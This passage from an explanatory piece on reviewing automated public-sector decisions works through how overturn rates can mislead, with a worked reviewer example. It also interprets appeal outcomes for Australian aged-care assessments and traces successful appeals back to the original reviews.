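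Agencies already have overturn rates (the share of outputs that reviewers change), but these are easy to misread. Green notes that some guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated, and an agency might respond by setting a target overturn rate. If a reviewer with the *EduPanel* rates checked 1,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong, she would object to 44 wrong decisions and 90 right ones. Overturning all 134 would give her an overturn rate of 13.4%, which looks reasonable beside an error rate of 10%. Yet 56 errors would remain, and two-thirds of her changes would replace a correct decision.

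Appeals provide an outside check on those changes. Aged Care Guide lists the outcomes of challenges to Australian assessments: 92 affirmed, 132 varied or set aside, 215 withdrawn and 102 without legal standing. Challenges succeeded in 59% of the 224 cases that reached a decision on the assessment, but in 24% of all 541. As with UnitedHealth's reversed refusals, neither percentage is the tool's error rate. The totals also don't show why people withdrew, and some may have given up on a strong case.

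An agency learns more by tracing each successful appeal back to the original review. If the appellant won with a hospital letter that nobody had asked for, the agency should change what its reviewers ask for. If she won on the same file the reviewer had, the reviewer missed something in it. And if the reviewer wrote at the time that the result was wrong but couldn't change it, the agency needs to give its reviewers more authority.
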